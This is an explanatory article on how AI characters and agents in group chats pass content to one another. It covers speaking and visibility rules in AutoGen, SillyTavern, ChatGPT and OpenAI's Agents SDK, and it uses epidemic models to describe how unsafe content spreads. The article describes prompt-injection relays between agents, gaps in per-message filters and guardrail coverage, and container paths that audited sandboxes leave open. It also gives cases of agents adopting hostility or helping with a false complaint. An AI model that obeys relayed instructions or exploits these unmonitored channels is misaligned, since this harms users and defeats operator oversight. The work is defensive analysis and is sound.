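# Passing messages between AI characters: routing, abstention and the spread of unsafe content

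## How one AI character's words become another's input

A language model is a program that reads text and writes what comes next. A model instructed to answer as, say, a medieval historian is an AI character, and a user can talk with several characters at once in the same chat window. Developers also build teams of models in which one searches the web, another drafts a report from the results and a third checks the draft. Each member of such a group is an agent, a language model with its own instructions and input that can send messages and sometimes use tools such as a browser. The role an agent is instructed to play is its persona.

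AI characters in a group can converse only because they read one another's messages. What a historian character writes, for example, becomes part of what the next character reads before it answers. Hostility, planted instructions and half-finished harmful plans can spread the same way. An operator can add a filter that scores each message, but some of this content gets through, either because no single message contains the harm or because the filter never scores the text that carries it.

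### A model keeps nothing between calls

According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, each request to generate text is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models, in which the developer's software sends the full conversation history with each request. If a character seems to remember what the user told it ten minutes ago, that is because software has sent those words to the model again.

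Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers. This saves the developer some work but doesn't give the model a memory. OpenAI still bills all earlier input in a chain of responses as input, as one would expect if the model has to process it again for each reply.

An agent's context is all the text it reads before writing its next message. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, explains how Google's open-source Agent Development Kit builds this context. The software starts with the agent's instructions and identity, adds selected events from a stored log of the conversation, sometimes attaches material from a longer-term memory, and discards the context after the call. The stored word-for-word record is called the transcript, and an agent may read all, part or none of it.

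Often an agent can't be given the whole conversation, because models have a maximum input length. ChatGPT shortens long conversations, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, warns that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Another remedy is a running summary, which the software updates as the conversation goes on and agents read in place of the full transcript. Lin writes that in Google's kit, a language model summarises the older events once the conversation passes a set threshold, and the system can then prune the originals. Later agents may therefore know what earlier ones wrote only through a summary that a model also wrote.

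When agents run as separate services, the system has to send context between them. An engineering post by Microsoft (2026) describes a project in which coordinator agents had to share the conversation history with specialist agents that kept no state.

### One turn, step by step

After the user sends a message, a router, which can be code or a model, applies two rules. The speaking rule determines which agent acts next, and it varies widely between products. The visibility rule determines which earlier messages that agent reads.

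The software then builds the context. Models work with a fixed set of labels for who is talking, which Lin gives as system, user and assistant, where "assistant" marks the model's own earlier words. No label exists for another character. If the software files another agent's messages under "assistant", Lin warns, the new agent will take the earlier agent's actions for its own. Google's kit therefore recasts such messages as reported speech, tagged to show that Agent B said them. Filing them under "user" would give the other character's words the same standing as the user's. The model cannot independently check the labels. OpenAI notes that the application sets them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

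Next the model writes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, put this step into a formula which, without its subscripts, reads:

x ~ π(· | C, r)

Here x is the new message, C is the context the agent has read, and r is the role it plays. The model, written π, assigns a probability to every message it could write. The dot stands for any of those possible messages, and the upright bar means "given", so the probabilities depend on the context and the role. The sign ~ means that the software draws x at random according to those probabilities.

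The same context can yield a courteous reply on one run and a rude one on the next. Contamination, a change for the worse in one agent's output caused by what another agent wrote, is therefore a shift in the odds and may not show in any given reply. Nothing in an ordinary conversation alters π, and several personas may share it. Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Party Chat* that one set of model weights can play every character in a scene if the context indicates which character is to speak. One character influences another only through C. If the offending text is removed from C, along with everything that other agents or summaries have derived from it, the next call proceeds as if nobody had written it.

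The finished message then goes to the per-message filter, a classifier that scores one message at a time and blocks those above a threshold. OpenAI's moderation model provides the scores but doesn't block messages. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it accepts text and images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to using the model, presents the scores as signals for the application's own policy and advises against treating them as automatic blocking decisions, so the developer has to decide what to block. If a product shows a reply word by word as it is generated, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, when the user may already have read it.

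Last, the software stores the message and delivers it. These are separate acts, and a product could hide a message from the user while leaving it where the next agent will read it. A check applied before storage is a write gate. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the gate stores each message as written, with parts redacted, or in a rewritten form. If the system keeps a running summary, it updates that as well:

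new M = Summarize(old M, x)

M is the summary. The formula means that a model writes a new summary from the old one and the latest message. The new summary then goes into C for the next speaker, and the process repeats.

### The historian, the villain and the guide

Suppose a user is in a group chat set in a ruined castle with three characters: a historian, a villain and a guide. The user says the siege sounds exaggerated, and the historian replies with dates and numbers. The villain then calls the user a dim little tourist who would not last an hour in his dungeon. When the software updates the running summary, it mentions a discussion of the siege and adds that "tempers are high", but leaves out the insult.

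The user politely asks the guide how to get to the east tower. In this chat, the visibility rule gives each character only the running summary and the user's latest message, so the guide's context contains the question and the summary's line about tempers but not the villain's words. The guide tells the user to try reading the sign for once.

Suppose the operator separately filters each message the characters write. An operator who wants a villain has to tolerate some rudeness, so assume that the insult and the guide's reply, which is merely unpleasant, both score below the filter's threshold.

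| Text | Who produces it | Does the filter score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remark about the siege | User | No |
| Dates and numbers | Historian | Yes, and it passes |
| Insult | Villain | Yes, and it passes |
| "Tempers are high" | Summarising model | No |
| Question about the tower | User | No |
| Guide's assembled context | Software | No |
| Harsh reply | Guide | Yes, and it passes |

The summary connects the villain to the guide, and the filter never scored it. Extending the filter to cover the summary would probably not help here, though OpenAI's moderation service can score a model's input as well as its output. OpenAI defines harassment as content that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language towards a target, and a report that tempers are high does none of these. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar summary, which states that "the discussion has become heated,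 with participants expressing strong disagreement".

A stricter threshold might catch the guide's reply, but the line would stay in the summary and the historian would read it on the next turn. Deleting the line isn't obviously right either, because it is true, and a guide that knows the mood is bad could be kinder. But the summary omits who insulted whom, so the guide can't tell whether the user was the target of the bad temper or the source of it.

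A single conversation cannot show whether the line made the guide curt, because each reply is sampled at random and the guide might have been curt without it. Experimenters therefore run the same conversation many times with a hostile character and many times with a neutral one in its place.

### Four things an agent can pass on

In the castle chat, a hostile tone spreads from one character to another even though nobody asked for it and, in this version, the second character never reads the hostile words.

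Instructions can spread between characters through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no authority to give one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as placing instructions in external content to try to make the model do something the user did not ask for, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Suppose the historian looks up the castle on a web page where a stranger has written that all visitors must confirm their tickets at a certain address. The historian includes this in its answer as a practical tip, and the guide reads the tip and starts sending people there.

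OpenAI ranks the instructions an agent receives by authority, with its own basic rules highest, then system, developer and user messages, then a set of default guidelines. Tool results, quoted text and messages from an assistant have no authority unless something higher up grants it. Anthropic takes a similar position on teams of agents in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models. When a Claude model directs subordinate agents, Anthropic wants it to treat any instructions in the work they return as information, not commands. In principle, then, the planted sentence has no authority at either hop, where a hop is one passage of content from an agent to the next.

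But these documents describe how the companies want models to behave, and the protection depends on source labels that are lost when one character relays another's words. The guide reads the stranger's sentence as the historian's advice, and if the software has labelled the historian as "user", the sentence carries a user's authority. The risk is greater when messages pass from a directing agent down to its subordinates. Under Anthropic's scheme, the directing agent acts as their operator or user, so an injected instruction that it repeats or acts on reaches them from a source they have good reason to obey.

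OpenAI traces prompt injection and several other failures to one root cause, a model following the wrong instruction. Tone doesn't fit that description. "Tempers are high" isn't an instruction, so a model could rank its instructions perfectly and still pick up the mood.

An unsafe plan already in progress raises a different problem. Suppose the villain and the user have spent an hour on a false complaint meant to get the castle's curator sacked. They have chosen the accusation, written the letter and found her employer's address. The user now asks the guide, which can send email, to send the letter. The request is ordinary and the user is entitled to make it, but the harm lies in the steps already taken. Lin's warning about mistaken identity may apply here, since an agent that mistakes the earlier steps for its own has less reason to question them. This is an inference, because Lin is concerned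 with getting tasks right and doesn't discuss harmful ones. If the visibility rule instead hides the earlier hour from the guide, the guide sees only a letter and an address and has little reason to object.

The last kind consists of harmless pieces that are harmful together. The historian mentions which house in the village a retired judge bought. The guide describes the footpath behind it, and the villain, asked in character, says how long the police take to arrive from town. Each answer could appear in a local newspaper. A filter that scores each message separately correctly passes all three, because none is harmful alone. A system that reads the whole transcript might detect the harm. If each character reads only its own exchanges with the user, none of them has all the pieces.

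### Blocking, refusal and abstention

A dangerous message can be missing from a chat for three different reasons, and the next agent reads something different in each case.

Software outside the agent does the blocking, using a filter or an input check to stop all or part of a message. The developer decides whether the transcript then contains nothing, a notice that the system removed a message, or a fragment. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the last case, in which a classifier interrupts the model as it writes and leaves only the few words already produced. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. In a group chat, that turn may well belong to another character, so blocking one character's response can lead the developer to edit another's lines.

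Anthropic uses "refusal" for a classifier stop, for an error returned when the input fails a check, and for a model declining in its own words. Only the last is a refusal in the narrower sense of a message in which an agent declines to do something. That message enters the conversation like any other. If the user asks the villain to threaten the curator's children and the villain declines, the other characters can read the objection and may take it up. The refusal probably also mentions threatening the curator's children. OpenAI cautions that a refusal can trigger a moderation flag when it discusses harmful content, so a developer who blocks every flagged message could delete the villain's objection.

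Abstention is an agent's choice to give up its turn and send nothing. A model always produces some output when called, so the software needs a way to signal abstention. Wei and colleagues use a special silence token. In one of their designs, each character outputs either a line of dialogue or the token at the start of every turn, and the software treats the token as leaving the turn to the others. If several characters produce lines, the software picks the most probable one. If none does, it waits a limited time for a human.

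An agent that abstains adds no words to the transcript, so it gives the next agent nothing to imitate or obey. Someone reading the castle transcript also could not tell whether the guide stayed silent because the villain's insult made any answer risky, because it had nothing to add, or because the router never called on it. The guide's silence doesn't change the summary either, so tempers are still described as high when the historian's turn comes.

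## Routing rules in chat products and agent software

After the villain's insult, the castle's router could have called on the historian instead of the guide, or shown the guide only the user's question. Developers publish documentation and source code that describe how their routers make these choices. These are good evidence of what a system permits and how it behaves by default, but not of how often a bad message does harm. Developers can also change most of the defaults.

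### How people take turns

People in conversation decide who speaks next without a router. In 1974 Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson proposed a short set of rules for how they do it. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates these rules for designers of AI characters. The current speaker may select the next one, for instance by asking Alice what she thinks. If the speaker selects nobody, anyone may start talking, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on.

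In the online chats that Liu and colleagues analysed, about 95% of messages addressed the whole group and 5% a particular person. A message to the whole group gives a router little information about who should reply, and models predict this poorly. GPT-4o named the right person about 70% of the time when the message addressed someone, but did no better than chance otherwise. Most software therefore uses its own rule to choose who replies to a group message.

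### Choosing the next speaker

A fixed order is the simplest such rule, and it resembles a formal debate more than a conversation. AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source kit for building teams of agents, includes one. Simplified, the rule in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._round_robin_group_chat* is:

speaker = agents[i]

new i = (i + 1) mod n

Here n is the number of agents and i is a counter that starts at 0. The first line picks the agent at position i in the list, so ties can't arise. The second adds one to the counter, and "mod n" returns it to 0 after the last agent. The function receives the conversation so far but doesn't use it, so nothing the villain writes can change who speaks next. The villain also gets its next turn regardless of how it behaved on the last one.

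SillyTavern, a program for chatting with AI characters, lets users choose between a fixed speaking order and a "natural" one. According to SillyTavern's *Group Chats*, in the natural order the software first searches the last message for characters' names and selects those it finds. It matches whole words only, and by default it ignores a character's mention of itself. Each character not named in the message then has a chance of being selected equal to its "talkativeness", which users can set from 0% to 100% and which defaults to 50%. If these steps produce no speaker, the software picks one character at random and ignores all other conditions.

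Naming a character therefore doesn't stop the others from replying. If the user names the guide and every character has the default setting, the guide will reply, but there is a 75% chance that at least one of the historian and the villain will too, assuming that the software makes a separate draw for each. When the user names nobody, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three draws fail. The software then picks a character at random, and can pick even one with its talkativeness set to 0%. Characters can also prompt replies by naming one another. In the program's auto-mode, where they keep talking without the user, the guide will reply if the villain insults it by name.

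Developers can also leave the choice to chance. AG2, a project that split off from AutoGen, has a random selection setting that uses only the list of members, not what anyone has written.

A model can choose the speaker instead. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes how this works in AutoGen. The software fills in a prompt with the agents' names, a short description of each and the conversation so far, and the model replies with the name of the next speaker. By default, the same agent can't speak twice in a row unless no other is available. A developer can narrow the list of candidates beforehand or replace the model with ordinary code.

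Sometimes the model's output names no agent, or several. AG2 then prompts it again, up to a set number of times. AutoGen's last resort has been to select the previous speaker again. A contributor, extrasmall0, reported that this happened even when the developer had forbidden repeat turns, and proposed a correction in *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback*. In the castle, this fallback could give the villain another turn straight after the insult.

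A selector model's prompt also includes the conversation, so the insult, or a sentence that a stranger planted on a web page, could affect who speaks next as well as what they write. Ordinary code that reads messages has a similar weakness. In one of Microsoft's examples for Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, the turn passes from a researcher to a writer once the researcher's message contains "I have finished". If the researcher quotes a page containing those words, the turn passes too early.

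Agents can also decide for themselves when to speak, as people do. Wei and colleagues' silence token is one way to allow this. In a system built by Liu and colleagues, each agent forms private "thoughts" alongside the conversation. When an event such as a new message occurs, the agent retrieves relevant memories, forms possible contributions, rates its motivation to express each one, and then decides whether to take part. Liu and colleagues drew the rating criteria, such as relevance, from a study of how 24 people decided whether to speak in group chats.

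Two agents may decide to speak at the same time, and the software then needs some version of "whoever starts first gets the turn". Synthetic Heart's *Peer SyntH Groups*, the guide to a small open-source project in which several bots share a chat, describes using delays. The main bot can reply immediately, while the others wait longer than a typical reply takes, so the main bot should have finished before they start. For example, they wait 20 seconds if the model needs 7 to 12.

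OpenAI brought self-selection to a mass-market product, though with only one AI in each chat. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes chats to which a user could invite up to twenty people. ChatGPT followed the conversation and used context to decide whether to reply or stay quiet, and anyone could call on it by name. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join group chats from July 9, 2026, and existing ones would become read-only.

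In a handoff, the active agent chooses the next agent and transfers control of the conversation to it. People in a group conversation also select the next speaker, but there others can cut in. Microsoft contrasts handoff with group chat, where a central orchestrator chooses the next agent. A handoff needs no tie-break because only one agent decides, but if that agent has accepted a planted instruction, it also controls where the conversation goes next.

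Some orchestrators write messages as well as choosing who speaks. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes Magentic, a pattern in which a manager agent plans the job, divides it among specialists, reviews their progress every round and plans again if they get stuck. If an unsafe step entered the manager's plan, a specialist would receive it as an ordinary assignment.

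### Declining a turn and ending the chat

An agent usually has to answer when the software selects it. In AutoGen and Agent Framework, the group chat requests a response from the selected agent and sends that response to all the others. Microsoft's guides describe no way for the agent to send nothing. It could write that it has nothing to add, but the other agents would receive that message too.

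When a developer's own code for choosing the next speaker returns an empty value, AG2 ends the conversation, as its *SpeakerSelectionResult* specifies. In AutoGen's selector chat, the model chooses the next speaker instead. Neither lets the turn pass in silence, though an empty value looks like a way to do that. Code moved from AG2 to AutoGen could therefore continue a conversation it was meant to end.

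SillyTavern lets the user mute a character, and a low talkativeness setting makes a character speak less often. The user can still force a muted character to speak. In both cases the character is silent because the software doesn't call the model, so this isn't abstention. Of these products, only ChatGPT's group chats let the model itself decide whether to speak.

Conversations between agents also need a way to stop. AutoGen's fixed-order chat has no default turn limit, so it runs indefinitely unless the developer supplies a stopping condition. Microsoft's examples set limits, such as 25 messages in AutoGen or five turns in Agent Framework. The example for Magentic allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets.

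These limits control cost and endless loops but do little to reduce exposure to unsafe content. Suppose the castle's characters speak in the order historian, villain, guide, with a limit of five turns and a shared transcript. The villain insults someone on the second turn. The guide reads the insult on the third turn, the historian on the fourth and the villain on the fifth, so every character has read it before the chat stops.

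Other stopping conditions depend on what agents write. One AutoGen example ends when the word "TERMINATE" appears, and a developer can restrict such a condition to messages from a particular participant. In an Agent Framework example, the chat ends when the reviewer's last message contains "approve". The code checks only for those letters, so "I cannot approve this" would end the chat just as an approval would. What happens next depends on what the developer does with the result.

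In SillyTavern's auto-mode, a new round starts five seconds after the last character has replied. Auto-mode switches off when the user starts typing, but replies already in the queue may still arrive. A user who types an objection to an insult may therefore see another character respond to the insult first.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents that can pass work to each other, organises their activity into runs. A run normally ends when an agent produces the final output. It can also stop with an error if an automatic check fails, or pause while a person decides whether to allow an action.

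### What each agent gets to read

Most group chats show every agent the whole transcript. AutoGen's group chats send each response to all other participants. In SillyTavern, the characters always share the history, whichever speaking rule the user has picked. Muting a character who has insulted someone therefore prevents new replies from that character, but the others still read the insult.

In Agent Framework, each agent has its own session, the object that manages its context. Microsoft says this is because different kinds of agent may manage context differently. After each turn, the orchestrator sends the response to all the other agents, so every session holds the full conversation. Separate sessions therefore give no protection against a bad message. They could also make cleaning up harder, since a developer who deletes the insult from one session would presumably still have to delete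 it from the rest.

When an AutoGen selector team finishes a task, the team and its members also keep the shared conversation history, and the next task continues from there unless the developer resets the team. An insult from one task can therefore remain in an agent's context during a later, unrelated task.

Placing one team inside another doesn't necessarily hide the inner team's discussion either. In Microsoft's example, a writer and a reviewer form a team within a larger AutoGen group. When they finish, the software publishes the messages from their result to the larger group, so the other members still read the exchange, but later than they would have in a single group.

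Software can share personas as well as messages. By default, SillyTavern gives the active character only its own character card, the text that describes its personality and background. An alternative mode joins the cards of all unmuted members, so the guide's prompt would describe the villain as cruel and sarcastic even before the villain had spoken. SillyTavern's documentation warns that this mode can confuse characters about who they are or merge their personalities. Some of the guide's rudeness could then come from the villain's description rather than the villain's messages.

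A developer can instead use a parent-message rule, under which an agent reads only its instructions and the message that called on it. This suits a manager that gives a specialist one self-contained task. If the user asks the guide about the tower, the guide reads that question and nothing about the insult. But the parent message can itself contain unsafe content. If the villain calls on the guide, the guide has to rely on what the villain puts in the request and can't check it against the conversation.

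An own-thread rule gives each agent a separate, continuing conversation with the user. The guide remembers what the user has asked it before but doesn't see the other characters' messages. This suits agents that should work independently, which Microsoft recommends running concurrently instead of in a group chat. The rule works well for keeping the insult from spreading between characters, but it also hides the plot against the curator from the guide.

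A running summary falls somewhere in between: in the castle it kept the mood and lost the insult.

In ChatGPT's group chats, OpenAI didn't use a person's private ChatGPT memory or create new memories from the conversation. However, when a user added someone to an existing chat, the new group began with a copy of that chat, including any messages the user had written before anyone else joined.

The visibility rule determines whether an agent can read the insult, and the speaking rule determines when, because an insult in an agent's stored history has no effect until the agent's turn. Self-selection complicates this because an agent must read the conversation to decide whether to join it, so every agent that considers speaking is exposed, even if it stays silent.

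### Which messages the built-in checks cover

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, automatic checks called guardrails do not cover every message between agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool checks run every time an agent uses a tool to which the developer has attached them.

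Suppose a developer builds a team in which one agent takes the user's question, another searches the web and a third writes the answer. The user asks about castle opening times, and the input check finds nothing wrong. The searching agent opens a page that contains a planted instruction. Unless the search tool has its own check, the instruction can pass to the writing agent unchecked. Adding an input check to the searching or writing agent wouldn't help, because input checks run only on the first agent in the chain. The output check examines only the final answer, which may be harmless even if an agent has already followed the instruction and sent an email.

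Coverage also depends on how the developer divides a conversation into runs. If the castle chat treats each character's turn as a separate run, each character is both first and last in its run, so its input and output checks both apply. If the three characters pass the conversation along within one run, neither check applies to the middle one. This follows from OpenAI's rules, though a user would see no difference in the chat window.

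A developer can run an input check before the agent starts or at the same time. If they run together, the agent may begin work before the check finishes. OpenAI recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be costly or risky, and running both at once when speed matters more, although the developer may then have to discard the agent's work.

Because of these gaps, OpenAI tells developers of manager-style teams to put checks next to any tool that has effects outside the conversation. A tool can also require human approval. When an agent tries to use such a tool, the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the action, even if the agent received the conversation by handoff or is working inside another agent's tool call. Someone could then stop the email about the curator, but approval would not catch the villain's insult because it involves no tool.

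Microsoft's guides to group chat in AutoGen and Agent Framework don't describe any content check between turns. A developer can add one, and the service that hosts the model may apply its own. The "guardrails" in Microsoft's post about Magentic are limits on the number of rounds, stalls and resets, not checks on what the agents write.

SillyTavern's guide to group chats likewise describes no content filter, although the user may connect the program to a model whose provider filters requests. OpenAI said that ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone in a group chat if anyone under 18 took part. This is sensible because everyone reads the same reply, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how the software examined individual messages.

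### Paths outside the routing rules

A routing rule covers only the paths that pass through the router. Developers often test coding or browsing agents by running many copies in parallel, each with its own task and conversation, and don't intend the copies to communicate. The Tencent Zhuque Lab paper *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines whether public software keeps the copies apart. The researchers traced the default settings and published launch instructions for 14 deployments across 15 code repositories, and ran five tests of their own.

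Developers commonly put each run in a container, which gives a program its own files and processes. In one coding-agent tool, two containers still shared a network by default. The researchers created three new markers in one container and read all three from the other, using only the tool's ordinary means of running commands. The second container had no copy of its own, and an attempt to read before anything had been sent failed. Switching off the second container's network stopped the transfer. Another tool gave each run a separate network, and a similar attempt there timed out.

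One run can affect another through stored data. One scoring program used the same workspace for different attempts at a task, and the researchers confirmed that one attempt could overwrite another's files. Some browser tests use the same web application and accounts for several runs, so one run might leave text where another could find it. Wu and colleagues identified that possibility from the code, and the software's scheduling rules make interference less likely. Other systems closed these routes, one by disabling networking in the containers it generated and another by creating fresh data for each trial.

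The audit shows that such paths exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the cases deliberately. They also gave the receiving container the sender's address and used no language model, so the tests don't show whether an agent would find a path and act on what it read. In their epidemic model of unsafe behaviour, a path makes exposure possible, but the receiving agent still has to adopt the behaviour. Text that moves through a shared folder or network never becomes a chat message, so an operator's per-message filter can't score it.

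### One insult under different rules

Suppose the villain has just insulted the user, who then asks the guide by name for the way to the east tower. The characters have no hidden channel between them, and the fixed order is historian, villain, guide. The user has read the insult in every case.

| Speaking rule | Visibility rule | Who else reads the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Whole transcript | The guide on this turn, the historian on the next, then the villain again |
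| Addressing by name, as in SillyTavern | Whole transcript | The guide, and any other character that the talkativeness draw brings in |
| Random choice | Whole transcript | Whichever character the software draws |
| Selection by a model | Whole transcript | The selector model, then the character it picks |
| Self-selection | Whole transcript | Every character that considers replying, even if it stays silent |
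| Handoff from the villain to the guide | Whole transcript | The guide; the historian only if it later receives the conversation |
| User calls on the guide | Parent message only | No other character |
| Villain calls on the guide | Parent message only | The guide, if the villain repeats the insult in its request |
| User calls on the guide | Own thread | Only the villain, when it next speaks |
| User calls on the guide | Running summary | The summarising model; the guide reads only that "tempers are high" |

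## Mathematical models of spread and of filter failure

Routing determines which agents read an insult or a planted instruction. How far that content then spreads depends on how many agents each affected agent reaches and how readily they take it up. A mathematical model can combine these two factors to show what would follow if its assumptions held, but it can't establish that they do.

### Agents as carriers

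Wu and colleagues apply a standard model of infectious disease to sessions, where a session is one agent working in one conversation. Each session is in one of four states. A susceptible session has a clean context. An exposed session has read unsafe content but has not acted on it or passed it on. An infected session repeats the content or acts on it. A recovered session has stopped doing so, or someone has isolated or reset it. Because the infection is in the context, a model can be infected in one conversation and susceptible in another, and the same content can reinfect a recovered session.

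The states apply to tone as well as to the prohibited actions Wu and colleagues had in mind. In the castle, the guide is exposed when it reads that tempers are high and infected when it snaps at the user.

An outbreak needs a seed, a session that goes wrong without having read anything unsafe. If this happens with probability p at each decision, and the group makes M independent decisions, the chance of at least one seed is:

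P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

Here 1 − p is the chance that one decision produces no seed, and (1 − p)^M is the chance that none of the M decisions does. If p is one in 10,000 (an invented rate, like the others in the worked examples below), the chance of at least one seed over 10,000 decisions is 63%. Small tests can't rule out much higher rates. Wu and colleagues calculate that 20 ordinary runs with no harmful actions are compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, at 95% confidence.

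The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of further sessions that one infected session infects while all the others are still susceptible:

R0 = d × q

The number of agents that an infected session reaches is d, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the content. With d = 4 and q = 0.2, R0 is 0.8. The seed infects 0.8 sessions on average, those infect 0.64, those infect 0.512, and so on. The expected total, including the seed, is:

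1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The general formula is 1 / (1 − R0), which holds only when R0 is below 1. With d = 6, R0 is 1.2, so each generation is on average larger than the last and the sum has no limit. A large cascade is then possible, but about 63% of seeds still die out if every infected session reaches six fresh ones.

| Illustrative case | d | q | R0 | Expected total | Chance that the seed infects nobody |
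|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 41% |
| More readers | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | No finite figure | 26% |
| Abstention halves d | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 64% |
| Training halves q | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 66% |

Halving d cuts the expected total by two-thirds, because each infection prevented would have caused others. But d counts only what infected agents pass on, so if abstention makes the historian quieter but not the villain, the villain's d doesn't change. d also depends on how long a session stays infected. A session that passes content to two agents an hour and stays infected for two hours has a d of 4. Resetting it after one hour would halve d and achieve as much as the abstention in the table.

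When agents run on different models, a single q no longer works, so Wu and colleagues use a matrix. Each entry gives the average number of sessions on one model that a session on another infects. R0 becomes the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of infected sessions eventually grows from one generation to the next.

### Small groups and shared models

The castle chat has only three characters, so an expected total of five is impossible. The formula gives this result because it assumes an unlimited supply of agents that have not yet received the content.

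Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested the d × q formula on six agents running xAI's Grok 4.3. One agent started with a false answer to an invented question, and the researchers varied how many others read it. With two, four and five readers, an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 agents accepted the answer, which is a third of the readers in each case, as the formula predicts. But when the researchers let the error spread until it stopped, in 12 of the 36 tasks, going from four connections per agent to five made no difference, because the error had already reached every agent that would accept it.

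The match with the formula is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had in effect fixed q themselves. They labelled each source with a reliability score, and the model followed those scores in all 420 decisions. In their separate computer simulations of 32 agents, which used no language model, the threshold at an R0 of 1 was not sharp. The error reached at least seven agents in about 5% of runs with an R0 of 0.64 and in about 20% with an R0 of 1.20.

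*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations with real models in groups of 30 assistants whose users exchange documents. Assistants infected early on passed planted instructions to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and the figure fell below 1 as the uninfected assistants ran out. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. An operator would probably gain more by finding the few agents that everyone reads than by lowering d slightly for all of them. Spread also varied by model, with the instructions reaching 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

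Agents in a small group also see the same content repeatedly. If the castle's characters share a transcript, the guide rereads the villain's insult every time it speaks. If the guide had an independent 20% chance of adopting the insult at each reading, the chance that it would do so within ten readings would be 89%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that has ignored a sentence once is likely to ignore it again.

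The problem is worse when agents share a model. Suppose q is 0.2 because one message in five works on the model, and a message that works on one copy works on all of them. With d = 4, R0 is still 0.8, but all four agents adopt one message in five and none of them adopt the rest. If they relay an adopted message unchanged, it keeps working, and every agent within reach adopts it. An operator who knew only the average of 0.8 would expect every outbreak to die out.

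In practice, operators rarely know even the average. Wu and colleagues measured a stand-in for q in controlled experiments, but they didn't measure d or the recovery rate, and they warn against inferring R0 from a test of a single handoff. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes five contacts per agent and multiplies this by measured attack success rates of 40% to 84% to get an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2. With two contacts, the range would be 0.8 to 1.7. These figures are also for new infections per round of contact rather than over the whole time an agent stays infected, so they aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' R0.

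Lowering d also leaves agents with fewer connections for checking one another's answers. In a worked example from Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, and an agent needs reports from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If an error crosses each connection 0.12 times on average, R0 in a network with enough connections for the vote can be as low as 0.64 when agents adopt the error a third of the time, but is at least 1.28 when they adopt it two-thirds of the time. The example assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which may not be true of copies of one model.

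Niu and colleagues also show that extra connections raise R0 only if each new reader gets the content at full strength. If a sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, R0 stays the same however many there are. In a group chat with a shared transcript, every reader gets the whole message, so a larger group has a higher R0.

### What a filter misses

The formula for seeds also applies to a per-message filter. If a filter misses 1% of unsafe messages and has to check 40 of them, the chance that it misses at least one is:

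1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

If a filter misses 1% of unsafe messages, the chance that at least one of 40 gets through is about one in three, provided that the misses are independent. They may well not be, since a filter that misses one phrasing tends to miss it every time. Clustered misses make it less likely that anything gets through, but more gets through when the filter does fail. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all 40 messages pass and a 99% chance that none do.

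Filter failures are likely to cluster when agents copy messages. A message that is spreading has already passed the filter once, so if the next agent repeats it word for word, it will probably pass again. A 99% catch rate on a varied set of test messages therefore does not reliably predict the catch rate at the second hop.

A filter also slows spread only through the paths it scores. Suppose an infected agent reaches six others and q is 0.2. If a filter that catches 99% of unsafe messages covers all six paths, R0 falls from 1.2 to 0.012. If two of the six agents instead get the content through a running summary that the filter never scores, R0 is 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from the summary.

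### Safe messages in an unsafe conversation

Even a filter that never makes a mistake can let harm through, as with the three answers about the retired judge's house. Suppose the castle's curator lives in a village of 400 houses, and the operator counts a message as safe if it leaves at least 20 houses where she might live. The historian mentions that she lives on Mill Lane, which has 40 houses. The guide adds that she can see the east tower from her kitchen, which is true of 30 houses in the whole village. The villain sneers at her green front door, which 25 houses in the village have. The filter correctly passes all three messages. But only one house on Mill Lane has both the view and the green door, so anyone who has read the whole chat knows where she lives.

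One counterexample is enough to prove that a conversation can be unsafe even when each message in it is safe. A better per-message filter wouldn't help, because the filter in the counterexample made no errors.

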